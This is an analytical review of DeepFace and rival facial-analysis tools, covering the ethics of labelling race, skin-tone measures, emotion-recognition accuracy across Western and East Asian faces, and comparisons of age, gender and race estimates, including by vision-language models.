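### Whether to label race at all

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe a dilemma for software designers. Ignoring race can leave existing inequality in place, but building racial categories into a system can reinforce divisions that societies created to stigmatise people. Benthall and Haynes propose replacing the categories with groups that an algorithm finds in data on social inequality, such as patterns of residential segregation.

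Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, called that replacement a grave error. They agree that race is a social construction but argue that it still affects people's lives, because others treat them according to the race they appear to be. Without the existing categories, researchers could not measure that treatment. Both papers discuss race labels in data generally and don't defend software that guesses race from a face.

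Khan and Fu's criticism applies directly to such software. Someone who counts as Black in the United States may not count as Black in Brazil, and the meaning of "white" has changed over time. When a dataset uses one country's categories as labels and a model learns them, the output looks like a physical measurement and doesn't show where the categories came from. The scheme also forces each person of mixed ancestry into a single category.

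Labelling race from photos is most justified where appearance itself may cause unequal treatment, as it may on GoFundMe, where donors see a portrait before they give. *Investigating Racial Disparities in Cancer Crowdfunding* had over half a million records, too many to label by hand, so it used DeepFace.

However, wrong labels can hide the discrimination such a study looks for. Suppose white people's campaigns raise $3,000 on average and Middle Eastern people's raise $2,000. If everyone labelled white is white, but half of the people labelled Middle Eastern are white too, the measured average for the Middle Eastern group is $2,500, and the gap appears to be half its true size. A random sample of a few thousand portraits, each labelled by several people, would often be better than half a million labels from DeepFace. It would be large enough to detect most important differences, and the raters'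 disagreements would show which labels to doubt.

### Skin tone as an alternative

Some researchers measure skin tone instead of race, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for *Gender Shades*. A program can calculate it from the colours in a photograph without deciding who belongs to which race. A common measure, which *TrustSkin* (2025) uses, is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*) × 180/π

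*L* is the lightness of the skin, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and *b* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. Higher angles mean lighter skin, and *TrustSkin* puts the boundary between Fitzpatrick types III and IV at 28 degrees. Skin with *L* = 65 and *b* = 18 has an angle of 40 degrees. If the same person stands in the shade and *L* falls to 58, the angle is 24 degrees, and the person moves from the lighter group to the darker one.

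Human raters can allow for shade, but the scales they use have problems too. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the Fitzpatrick scale came from work on mainly white people and represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers more of the world's population, but lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) cites criticism of the Monk scale's limited range of tones and inconsistent colours in printed copies.

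The ten tones of the Monk scale are also hard to tell apart. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), trained annotators followed a ten-page protocol and compared each person with reference pictures, yet they chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time. They were within one step 88% of the time, so the scale works better for broad comparisons than for exact labels.

Skin tone is a better measure than race when the suspected cause is physical, as with the face detectors that Cook and colleagues tested. It can also reveal differences within a race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* examines the range of skin tones among generated people whom classifiers label Black, which a count of Black faces would not show.

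Skin tone can't replace race labels in a study of how people treat different ethnic groups. Karkkainen and Joo measured the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin colour, for the faces in their own collection. It varied widely within each group and overlapped too much between East Asian and white faces to separate them. A study that recorded only skin tone would therefore be unable to detect discrimination against East Asians.

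## Emotion recognition on Western and East Asian faces

DeepFace's emotion model assigns each face one of seven labels: angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise or neutral. The age, gender and race models are retrained versions of VGG-Face, but the emotion model is a much smaller network that Serengil designed and trained from scratch on FER-2013, a set of small greyscale photographs from the web.

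### A small network with seven outputs

Serengil explains the design in the tutorial *Facial Expression Recognition with Keras* (2018). The network takes a greyscale picture of 48 by 48 pixels. Five convolutional layers, with steps between them that shrink the picture, reduce it to 128 numbers. Three fully connected layers then turn those numbers into a score for each emotion. Based on the layer sizes in the code, the network has about 1.5 million weights, roughly a ninetieth as many as the age model.

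Serengil doesn't say in the tutorial that the library uses these exact weights. However, *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) also describes DeepFace's emotion model as a convolutional network trained on FER-2013, so the tutorial's scores are probably a good guide.

The network labelled 57.4% of the 3,589 test images correctly. A program that called every face happy would have scored 24.9%. On its own training images the network scored 92.1%, so it had memorised a good deal that didn't carry over to new faces. The tutorial's confusion matrix gives these results:

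| Label in FER-2013 | Test images | Labelled correctly | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 895 | 77.8% | neutral (8.9%) |
| Surprise | 415 | 73.0% | fear (10.1%) |
| Neutral | 607 | 54.5% | sad (14.5%) |
| Angry | 467 | 45.8% | neutral (18.4%) |
| Sad | 653 | 43.6% | neutral (23.1%) |
| Disgust | 56 | 42.9% | angry (17.9%) |
| Fear | 496 | 41.9% | sad (17.9%) |

Anyone using DeepFace's emotion labels needs to know how often each label is correct. In this test, 208 of the 503 faces labeled "fear" (41%) showed fear. The "neutral" label was correct for 44% of the faces that received it, and the "happy" label for 77%.

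The scores that come with the labels are also unreliable, so a score of 95% for "angry" doesn't mean a 95% chance that the label is right. The average loss on the test images, −log *p* for the correct emotion, was 2.28. Giving each of the seven emotions an equal probability would produce a loss of 1.95. The network is much more accurate than that but has a higher loss, which can only happen if it often gives a wrong emotion a probability close to 1. Training for less time would probably have helped. A reader who commented on the tutorial stopped training after seven rounds and got a slightly lower accuracy, 54.3%, with a loss of only 1.20.

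*Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013), the organisers' report on the contest that introduced FER-2013, gives the winner, Yichuan Tang, a score of 71.2%. Serengil wrongly puts the winning score at 34%, and on that basis calls DeepFace's 57% acceptable. James Bergstra, a co-author of the report, also built a network in which only the final layer was trained, and it reached 60%. The contest used a different part of the test images, so the comparison is not exact, but DeepFace's model would not have done well. Serengil later got 66% with Auto-Keras, a program that searches for a good network design, but doesn't mention adding that network to DeepFace.

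### Photographs from a search engine

Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville collected FER-2013 with Google image search. They combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 searches, and kept the first 1,000 images from each. OpenCV software found the faces, and people then removed mislabeled images and some duplicates and corrected the cropping. Finally, two colleagues sorted the search words into seven broad emotions.

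The final collection has 35,887 faces. A quarter of them (8,989) are happy and only 547 show disgust, so the network had few examples of disgust to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report the collection's racial mix. It probably has too few dark-skinned faces if the OpenCV software missed them as often as the version Cook and colleagues tested, but nobody seems to have checked.

Each FER-2013 label comes from a search term. A search engine matched the term to a web page, and a person then glanced at the picture and accepted it. In a small experiment, Ian Goodfellow found that people's answers matched the labels 65% of the time, plus or minus 5 points. People got 68% right on 1,500 photographs in which members of his laboratory acted out the seven expressions, so the intended emotion was certain. Goodfellow concluded that label errors didn't make the task much harder for a person.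 DeepFace's 57% is only about eight points below the 65% that people achieved.

Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, quote the 65% as the accuracy of the labels. It is actually the rate at which people and labels agree, and either can be wrong. Their own work at Microsoft is better evidence of the noise. They had ten crowd workers label every face again, with contempt as an eighth option, and tested how often smaller groups of workers reached the same majority verdict as all ten. Many of these faces don't have one obvious emotion, and three workers matched the full group in only 46% of cases, five in about 67%, and seven in more than 80%.

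Barsoum and colleagues trained and tested a network on the new, cleaner labels. It did much better than Serengil's on most emotions, with 94% for happiness and 82% for anger, but it was also larger, so the labels can't account for all of the improvement. Sadness improved to 68%, yet the network still misclassified 23% of sad faces as neutral, the same share as Serengil's.

### Two Western and two Taiwanese collections

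Li, Yeh and Huang, of National Taiwan University, tested whether software developed mainly on Western faces works equally well on East Asian ones. They used four collections of studio photographs of people posing emotions. The two Western collections are the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF), with 70 young adults, and the Radboud Faces Database (RaFD), from which they took only the Caucasian adults. The two Taiwanese collections are Chen's, with 29 professional performers, and Tu's, with 20 young and 41 older adults.

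The study tested DeepFace with the RetinaFace detector, and FaceReader 9. It used FaceReader's separate model for East Asian faces on the Taiwanese photographs, so neither program's settings put it at a disadvantage.

On images selected for rater agreement, DeepFace identified the emotion correctly for 87% of the Western faces and 71% of the East Asian ones. FaceReader scored 100% and 85%. Every rater agreed on the emotion in the Western images, but for Tu's photographs, Li and colleagues had only the average ratings of four groups (young and older men and women). They included an image if all four averages indicated the same emotion, so individual raters could still have disagreed. The emotion may therefore be less clear in some of Tu's photographs than in the Western ones, which would exaggerate the gap.

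To compare emotions they needed more images, so they lowered the bar to 90% agreement. Too few faces of fear and disgust passed even then. These are the shares labelled correctly for the other four emotions, with a last row that averages them with equal weight:

| | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, East Asian | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 88.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
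| Surprised | 68.2% | 65.2% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Angry | 85.7% | 61.8% | 98.2% | 64.7% |
| Sad | 79.1% | 47.8% | 100% | 58.7% |
| All images | 87.1% | 76.5% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| Equal weight | 83.2% | 65.8% | 99.6% | 78.0% |

The row for all images understates the accuracy gap between Western and East Asian faces because happy faces, the easiest to recognize, make up 57% of the East Asian images that DeepFace processed and 41% of the Western ones. Weighting each emotion equally increases the gap from 11 to 17 percentage points for DeepFace and from 11 to 22 for FaceReader.

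Most of the gap comes from anger and sadness. DeepFace recognised 22 of 46 sad Taiwanese faces (47.8%), compared with 34 of 43 Western ones (79.1%). With so few images, the 47.8% could easily be off by ten points or more, but the difference between the groups is too large to be explained by chance. DeepFace recognised surprise about equally badly in both groups.

Li and colleagues conclude that measurements of happiness are accurate across races and safe to use in cross-cultural research. Their results don't support this for DeepFace. It recognised all 98 happy Western faces but missed 30 of 261 East Asian ones, and in Tu's collection it missed about a quarter. The conclusion is more reasonable for FaceReader, but the study reports only how many happy faces each program recognised. A researcher would also need to know how often each program labels other faces as happy.

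Both tools were also less accurate on older faces. Among the Taiwanese faces, DeepFace was right for 79.9% of the young adults and 61.0% of the older ones, and FaceReader for 91.8% and 77.3%. DeepFace recognised anger in only 4 of 12 older faces. The Western collections contain no older adults, so age explains part of the apparent race gap. Without the older Taiwanese faces, and with the four emotions weighted equally, DeepFace scores about 71% on East Asian faces, still 12 points below its Western score.

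Li and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to training data with too few East Asian faces. They also considered bone structure, since Caucasian faces tend to have more prominent features, which might make expressions easier to read. But men's faces also have more prominent features than women's, and each program did as well on women as on men. This argument is indirect and doesn't rule out much. People in Taiwan may also pose sadness or anger differently, and the study can't separate the effect of unfamiliar faces from that of unfamiliar ways of showing emotion. FaceReader may also have scored perfectly because its training images included the two Western collections, which are very widely used. Outsiders can't check this because the training images are not public.

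### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call an instrument measurement-invariant if it treats people from different groups alike whenever they have the same true value. For an emotion label this means

P(label | expression, group) = P(label | expression)

so that once the expression is fixed, the group makes no difference to the label. A kitchen scale that reads low only for red apples breaks this rule. It may still be useful for comparing one red apple with another, but not for comparing red with green.

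DeepFace detects about 79% of sad Western faces but only 48% of sad East Asian faces, which can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose a researcher photographs 1,000 people in Stockholm and 1,000 in Taipei, and 200 in each city look sad. At these rates, DeepFace would find about 158 of the sad faces in Stockholm and 96 in Taipei. Ignoring false alarms, the researcher would report that people in Stockholm look sad far more often, and the whole difference would come from the software. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Li and colleagues recommend first checking the software on a small labelled sample of one's own images. For a comparison between countries, that sample has to include images from every country involved.

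The study's accuracy scores are best read as upper limits. Everyone faced the camera in good light and tried to show one emotion clearly, and the researchers discarded every picture that left human raters in doubt. Few photographs taken outside a laboratory meet these conditions. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025), posed collections contain standardised portrayals meant to be as recognisable as possible, and spontaneous expressions vary much more. The gap between the groups, however, could be larger or smaller on everyday photographs.

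### Expressions that nobody posed

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested the classifiers on 937 short videos. FaceReader 7 and Microsoft's emotion software were among the eight, but DeepFace was not. In 467 videos, people acted an emotion on instruction. The other 470 show students watching film and television clips chosen to provoke emotions. Fourteen volunteers also labelled every video.

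| | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 72.5% |
| Facet | 61.9% |
| FaceReader | 57.3% |
| Neurodata Lab | 56.8% |
| Visage Technologies | 55.1% |
| Microsoft | 52.6% |
| Affectiva | 50.5% |
| MorphCast | 48.6% |
| CrowdEmotion | 48.4% |

These figures cover both posed and spontaneous videos. Most of the programs did worse on the spontaneous ones, so their scores on those alone would be even lower.

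The human lead warrants some caution. The students never reported what they felt. The people who compiled the database decided which emotion each spontaneous video showed, and people have a natural advantage at guessing what other people decided. Also, only three spontaneous videos were labelled as anger, compared with 196 as happiness.

In other tests, people and software scored closer together. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (2020) reports 65.1% for people and 65.4% for software, and both did worse on spontaneous expressions. *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos* (Keinert, Pistrosch and colleagues, 2025) cites another comparison in which Facet beat people on posed expressions (69.8% to 62.0%) and did equally well on spontaneous ones (45.5% to 39.4%). Facet was also the best program in the eight-way test,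 so a good program can probably match people on some sets of videos, though matching them on spontaneous expressions is not much of an achievement when the program scores only 45.5%.

Software can also fail by giving no answer. In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021) tested FaceReader 8 on 1,246 posed photographs and 1,387 stills from films. After they dropped the faces that the program rated as poorly detected, it had no usable result for 0.9% of the posed photographs and 74.2% of the stills. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy was 31% on such stills and 97% on the posed photographs. If the 31% counts only the faces it processed, FaceReader correctly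 labelled about 8% of all the film stills. Microsoft's program skipped a fifth of the stills and did about as well as people on the rest.

### Newer models

Keinert and colleagues trained a model for a therapy app on selfie videos of 63 people, mostly students, performing 16 emotions. The model separated positive from negative emotions as well as trained observers did, with an average recall of 92.9% against their 91.0%. On the 16 individual emotions, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 90%, and the observers' from 87% to almost 100%. The observers scored far higher than people in other studies. Each emotion came with its own fixed sentence and body movement, so they may partly have learned to recognise these cues.

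Salas-Cáceres and colleagues confirmed the manufacturer's claim that FaceReader 10 is about 97% to 99% accurate on two sets of posed photographs. On CREMA-D, a collection of videos of actors speaking short sentences with different emotions, it did worse than random guessing. They also tested several vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. These models leaned heavily towards "happy" and hardly ever recognised fear or anger. A conventional network trained on AffectNet beat them all.

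The vision-language models they describe are mostly small, and larger models do better on posed faces. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary of a study on 672 posed photographs, reports scores of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 84% for Google's Gemini 2.0 and 74% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Larger and newer models still seem to have trouble, though. AIMultiple, a technology review site, tested 12 more recent models on 70 face photographs, and the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 67%. The models recognised anger only 22% of the time. With 70 photographs the margin of error is about 11 points, so the ranking is unreliable, but the anger result is too low to be due to chance.

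Some of these scores may depend more on how the researchers prompted the model than on what it can do. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (very strong). The benchmark's creators had concluded that vision-language models do little better than chance. But their standard instruction required the model to list exactly 25 emotions per face, even if it detected only three.

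Hallmen and colleagues instead asked a separate question for each emotion ("Does this face express anger?") and used the probability that the model gave to "yes". They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance like the kappa in Khan and Fu's study of race labels and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so being four steps apart counts 16 times as much as being one step apart. On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, the results were:

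| Agreement with one expert | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Eleven models, written answers | 0.425 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven models, probability of "yes" | 0.553 |
| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

With the better questions, every model agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did, even though these were general-purpose models with no special training. However, the gain was small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed faces. Agreement among the experts is also a modest standard, at only 0.20 over all 40 emotions. For one portrait, one expert gave "relief" the highest possible score while two others saw none.

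### Whether a face shows a feeling

A deeper objection to emotion labels is that software can't tell from a face what a person feels.

The idea that emotions can be recognized from faces comes from basic emotion theory, which Silvan Tomkins proposed and Paul Ekman made famous. According to this theory, a few emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, each have an innate and universal facial expression. Dupré and colleagues point out that most emotion software uses this list. DeepFace uses it too, and adds neutral.

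Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged the theory in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. According to a summary by Salas-Cáceres and colleagues, the review argues that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and make the face without feeling the emotion. An angry person may scowl, but so may someone who is concentrating or confused. The patterns also vary between people, situations and cultures.

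An invented example shows how a program can detect scowls perfectly and still be poor at recognizing anger. Suppose a person is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 20 of them. In the other 950 moments, they scowl 38 times, while concentrating or in bright sunlight. A program that detected every scowl and labeled it anger would be right 20 times out of 58, or 34%, and would miss 30 of the 50 angry moments. Better photographs or a bigger network would not help, because the missing information isn't in the face.

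One reply in defense of basic emotions came from Ekman, who argued that people learn "display rules", customs about which feelings to show and when. On this view, an employee may smile at a rude customer even though anger is still linked to scowling. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. It also doesn't help software users, who can't tell from a photograph whether someone is following a display rule.

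In some studies, people from many cultures matched the same posed faces to the same emotions. This is good evidence that people share ideas about what anger looks like, but it doesn't show how often angry people look that way.

A third reply is that faces may contain more information than observers notice. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), ten psychology students sorted videos of faces into five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They recognised fear 19% of the time, while a trained classifier did better than chance, which is some evidence for facial patterns specific to an emotion. But on disgust, amusement and neutral faces, the classifier did about as well as the students, who got between 33% and 44% right. A link of that strength between face and emotion could interest psychologists but still be useless for judging one person from one picture.

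The evidence favours Barrett's side on the practical question. Feelings and faces are probably connected, but too loosely for an expression label to show what someone feels. The most direct test is to ask people what they felt. In a study by Anna Tcherkassof and Damien Dupré that did this, cited by Keinert and colleagues, human observers were more accurate than the software, but accuracy was low overall.

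The two sides would also judge the same label by different standards. If basic emotion theory is right, "sad" is correct when the person is sad and shows it, and a posed photograph fairly represents how real sadness looks. On Barrett's view, "sad" can at most be correct about what observers see, and only for observers with a particular background. Some psychologists prefer a third account, that expressions are signals to other people. A pout might then mean "comfort me", whatever the person feels, and none of DeepFace's seven labels would quite fit.

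DeepFace's training labels best fit perceived emotion, since they record the emotion word attached to a picture on the web and by a few human checkers. They could suit a study of how voters perceive a candidate's portrait, but they can't tell an employer whether staff are unhappy, because DeepFace doesn't measure feelings. European Union law also largely bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. Researchers comparing perceived emotion across cultures still have to decide whose perception counts. If observers in Taipei call a face sad and observers in Stockholm call it neutral, both labels correctly record what people saw, but a program with one output per face can't match both.

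## Toolkits compared on the same photographs

Two studies from 2026 each compared DeepFace and its rivals on the same photographs. In both, the best overall scores came from a model that the testers had built or already chosen for their own research. The studies' results differ on whether DeepFace or FairFace is better at labelling race.

### UTKFace and 2,000 advertisements

*Age, Gender and Race Prediction from Faces*, by Tijmen Jansen (TimmaJ on Hugging Face), compares Jansen's own new model with five existing ones, so Jansen has an interest in the result. Jansen trained the model on 116,504 pictures from FairFace and UTKFace, a collection of web photographs of people aged 0 to 116, and kept about 3,800 UTKFace pictures for testing.

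| UTKFace | Age error (MAE) | Within five years | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen's model | 4.66 | 65.2% | 97.3% |
| MiVOLO v2 | 5.84 | 57.4% | not listed |
| CLIP | 8.86 | 41.6% | 97.3% |
| InsightFace | 10.05 | 36.7% | 91.5% |
| FairFace | 12.37 | 32.5% | 78.4% |
| DeepFace | 13.30 | 29.7% | 69.9% |

CLIP, the general-purpose network for images and text, was not trained to estimate age or gender. It can still label a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a woman", and choosing the closest description.

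Jansen's other test used 1,000 real and 1,000 AI-generated advertising images, each labelled by three people. None of the models had been trained on these images. They all received the same crop of each face, except MiVOLO, which used its own detector and also took the body as input.

| Advertisements | Age error (MAE) | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Race macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen's model | 4.98 | 96.2% | 81.0% | 0.690 |
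| MiVOLO v2 | 5.63 | 97.2% | none | none |
| DeepFace | 6.42 | 88.8% | 74.4% | 0.566 |
| InsightFace | 7.23 | 91.2% | none | none |
| FairFace | 7.55 | 91.2% | 66.9% | 0.573 |
| CLIP | 9.36 | 97.2% | 55.6% | 0.580 |

DeepFace's age error was less than half as large on the advertisements, which moved it from last place to third. Its gender accuracy rose by 19 points.

Jansen acknowledges that the new model had trained on other pictures from the UTKFace collection, and that its rivals received the test pictures without their usual alignment step. Jansen therefore calls the test on advertisements the fair comparison. According to the model card's summary, the new model leads on race in both tests, but the card's UTKFace comparison has no race scores.

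### Portraits, age collections and generated faces

The other comparison is in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, by Mengting Wei and colleagues. They used FairFace to measure who appears in AI-generated pictures and tested DeepFace and InsightFace to check their choice of FairFace.

Their test photographs included the 739 laboratory portraits and three age collections. FACES has posed portraits of adults, FG-NET has pictures of 82 people at different ages, many of them children, and APPA-REAL has labels for apparent age. The researchers also made 40,000 faces with eight image generators, 100 for each combination of generator, gender, race and age group. They scored age in five bands: 0–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–59, and 60 or over.

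| Test | Pictures | DeepFace | InsightFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, FACES | 2,052 | 56.6% | 51.8% | 71.8% |
| Age, FG-NET | 1,002 | 23.5% | 22.4% | 86.2% |
| Age, APPA-REAL | 7,591 | 55.3% | 43.4% | 73.2% |
| Age, generated | 40,000 | 37.3% | 39.8% | 70.7% |
| Gender, portraits | 739 | 81.5% | 86.7% | 97.0% |
| Gender, generated | 40,000 | 81.3% | 77.5% | 99.2% |
| Race in five classes, portraits | 739 | 70.0% | none | 86.6% |
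| Race in four classes, portraits | 739 | 79.7% | none | 90.0% |
| Race in five classes, generated | 40,000 | 75.8% | none | 78.9% |
| Race in four classes, generated | 40,000 | 80.2% | none | 87.9% |

Wei and colleagues report two different scores for FairFace on FACES. The score is 86% in their text, but their table lists 71.83% for FACES and 86.16% for FG-NET, so they probably swapped the two collections in one place. The text seems slightly more believable, because there they describe FG-NET and APPA-REAL as harder, since both include children. They also give a combined accuracy of 73.0%, which is exactly the result for FG-NET and APPA-REAL together if FG-NET's score is 71.83%, although they say the figure covers all three collections. This evidence is weak, but FairFace is far ahead of DeepFace on both FACES and FG-NET whichever version is correct.

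FairFace was the most accurate toolkit in every row of this table. But on Jansen's advertisements, DeepFace was more accurate than FairFace, by 7.5 points on race and about a year on age. The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain either result.

### How the faces were cropped

In a student report, *Bias in Facial Classification ML Models*, Connelly, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested how cropping affects the results. They took about 9,800 pictures from UTKFace and ran both toolkits on the original photographs and on ready-made crops of the same people. They also varied the detector.

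| Toolkit and detector | Pictures | Age band right | Gender right | Race right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, OpenCV | cropped | 8% | 19% | 20% |
| DeepFace, OpenCV | original | 15% | 66% | 59% |
| DeepFace, MTCNN | cropped | 15% | 72% | 68% |
| DeepFace, MTCNN | original | 16% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepFace, no detector | cropped | 16% | 67% | 70% |
| DeepFace, no detector | original | 15% | 73% | 65% |
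| FairFace, dlib | cropped | 61% | 89% | 77% |
| FairFace, dlib | original | 62% | 92% | 79% |
| FairFace, no detector | cropped | 61% | 89% | 77% |
| FairFace, no detector | original | 27% | 76% | 45% |

DeepFace's gender score ranged from 19% to 78% on the same people. The 19% is probably due more to missed faces than to wrong labels. In an earlier trial on another collection, DeepFace's default settings failed to find a face in about 70% of the pictures, and a tight crop may leave the OpenCV detector too little of the image to find a face.

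The last row probably explains FairFace's poor result in Jansen's UTKFace test. In that test, FairFace got 28.2% of age bands and 78.4% of genders right, almost the same as the 27% and 76% that Connelly and colleagues measured on whole photographs without a detector. Jansen most likely used whole photographs too. FairFace's age score more than doubled with its normal dlib step, so its 12.37-year error in Jansen's test doesn't show how it performs when used as intended.

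When cropping a face, Jansen's software adds a margin of 35% of the face box on every side. Reducing the margin to 25% lowered the new model's race accuracy by 2.8 points.

Giving every model the same crop, as Jansen did with the advertisements, can also favor some models, because each was trained on faces cropped differently. DeepFace's age and gender models were trained on faces with a 40% margin, but the library adds none by default. If Jansen's shared crops had the 35% margin, they suited DeepFace better than its default crops do, and someone using the defaults could get an error above 6.42 years.

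### Children, and ages given in bands

In the student experiment on UTKFace, DeepFace put about 15% of people in the right age band with almost every setting, so cropping doesn't explain its age errors. When the students ran it on the whole collection, it didn't put anyone under 10 or anyone aged 70 or over in the right band.

A small share of children in the photographs can greatly raise the average error. A model might be off by 6.4 years on adults and estimate that three-year-olds are 28. If a fifth of the pictures show three-year-olds, its average error is 0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 25, or about 10 years. Advertisements presumably show fewer small children than UTKFace does, which would account for much of DeepFace's improvement.

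A larger study, *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, 2026), found the same pattern when it tested 34 age models on eight collections. DeepFace's error was 6.5 years on MORPH, whose mug shots show nobody under 16, and 14.4 years on FG-NET. On UTKFace it was 9.9 years, compared with 13.30 in Jansen's test. Ren used only 100 pictures from most collections, so the UTKFace figure could easily be off by a year or two. The rest of the difference may come from how the two testers prepared the photographs.

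The scoring method also affects which toolkit looks better on age. FairFace gives an age band, so measuring its error in years requires replacing the band with a single number, such as its midpoint. For a ten-year band, the midpoint is off by 2.5 years on average even if FairFace always picks the right band. Jansen measured errors in years, which puts FairFace at a disadvantage.

Wei and colleagues used five age bands whose edges all match FairFace's own, which probably helps FairFace. But FairFace's lead of at least 48 points on FG-NET is far too big for the scoring to explain.

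Ren blames broad age bands for the errors of more than 13 years that four other models made, and estimates that using eight bands between 0 and 100 makes an error of about six years unavoidable. Each band is 12.5 years wide, so six years is roughly the largest possible error when a model picks the correct band. The average is about three years if ages are spread evenly, so those four models must also have picked the wrong band very often.

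### Why the race ranking reverses

Jansen's annotators had four race categories (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic), whereas the five in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* include Indian. Confusing an Indian face with an East Asian one therefore counts as an error only in the second comparison.

Merging race classes doesn't help both toolkits equally. When Wei and colleagues merged Indian and Latino, FairFace's lead over DeepFace shrank from 17 points to 10 on the portraits but grew from 3 to 8 on the generated faces. The FairFace-trained detector that Sambandham and Schön used scored over 90% on generated portraits when it had to distinguish only white, Black, Asian and Indian faces.

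DeepFace classifies race more accurately than FairFace in the advertisements, but FairFace is slightly ahead on macro-F1, which gives each race equal weight. DeepFace's advantage must therefore come mainly from the most common groups. CLIP has the lowest accuracy of the three but the highest macro-F1. All three do badly on Latino faces, for which Jansen gives F1 scores of 0.34 for CLIP, 0.19 for DeepFace and 0.07 for FairFace.

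The AI-generated half of the advertisements also raised DeepFace's overall race accuracy to 74.4%. On the real photographs, DeepFace scored 66.6%, against 80.5% for Jansen's model. It must therefore have scored about 82% on the generated ones, where Jansen reports a slight lead for DeepFace.

The labels come from different sources as well. Three strangers labelled each advertisement, so a model scores well if its estimates of race and age match theirs. For the generated faces, the prompt is the label. Wei and colleagues noticed that the "teenagers" often looked the same as the "young" adults, so the generator caused some of the age errors. UTKFace has a label in every file name, and Jansen treats its ages as exact, but Connelly and colleagues point out that nobody knows how carefully its makers labelled pictures taken from the web.

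Overall, the results favour FairFace for race when the software can align the faces properly. It was far more accurate than DeepFace on clear portraits, somewhat more accurate on generated faces, and about equally accurate on the advertisements when each race is given equal weight. Its advantage on gender is more consistent, since it was more accurate in all four tests.

### Training on the test collection

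Jansen's model estimated age more accurately than MiVOLO v2, by 1.18 years on UTKFace but only 0.65 years on the advertisements. It was trained on UTKFace, which may account for roughly half of its lead there.

Networks trained under controlled conditions show how much age error can vary with the source of the photographs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) reports a network trained first on IMDB-WIKI and then on AgeDB. Its error was 5.81 years on AgeDB, 8.45 on UTKFace and 10.82 on FG-NET. The error was lower, at 4.83 years, on MORPH, which was also unfamiliar to the network but consists of uniform mug shots. When training on AgeDB started from random weights instead, the error on FG-NET was 18.87 years.

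A low error can therefore come from easy pictures, familiar pictures or a good model, and a single test can't distinguish between these. MiVOLO's results are more convincing than most because it was the best of the existing models on age in both of Jansen's tests and the best of the 22 specialised models in Ren's.

### Language models as rivals

General-purpose language models that accept pictures now estimate age better than almost every specialised toolkit. Ren asked 12 of them for a single number, without giving examples or further training, and they took 12 of the top 13 places. Only MiVOLO broke the run, in third. These are some of the age errors in years:

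| Model | UTKFace | MORPH | FG-NET | Average of eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepFace | 9.9 | 6.5 | 14.4 | 9.1 |

Ren ran these tests in February 2026, and newer models may do better. Even GPT-4o, an older model, did well in *VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026). Its error on UTKFace was 4.93 years, close to the 4.66 of Jansen's model, which was trained on that collection. On FG-NET its error was 3.73 years, and its estimates were 3.27 years too low on average, so almost all of the error was in one direction. A user could correct much of it with a small labelled sample.

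Language models can also recognise famous people, which complicates tests on celebrities. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of Will Smith at 32. Google's Gemma 3 estimated his age as 50, close to his real age when the model's training data ended, and gave the same answer when the researchers covered the picture in noise.

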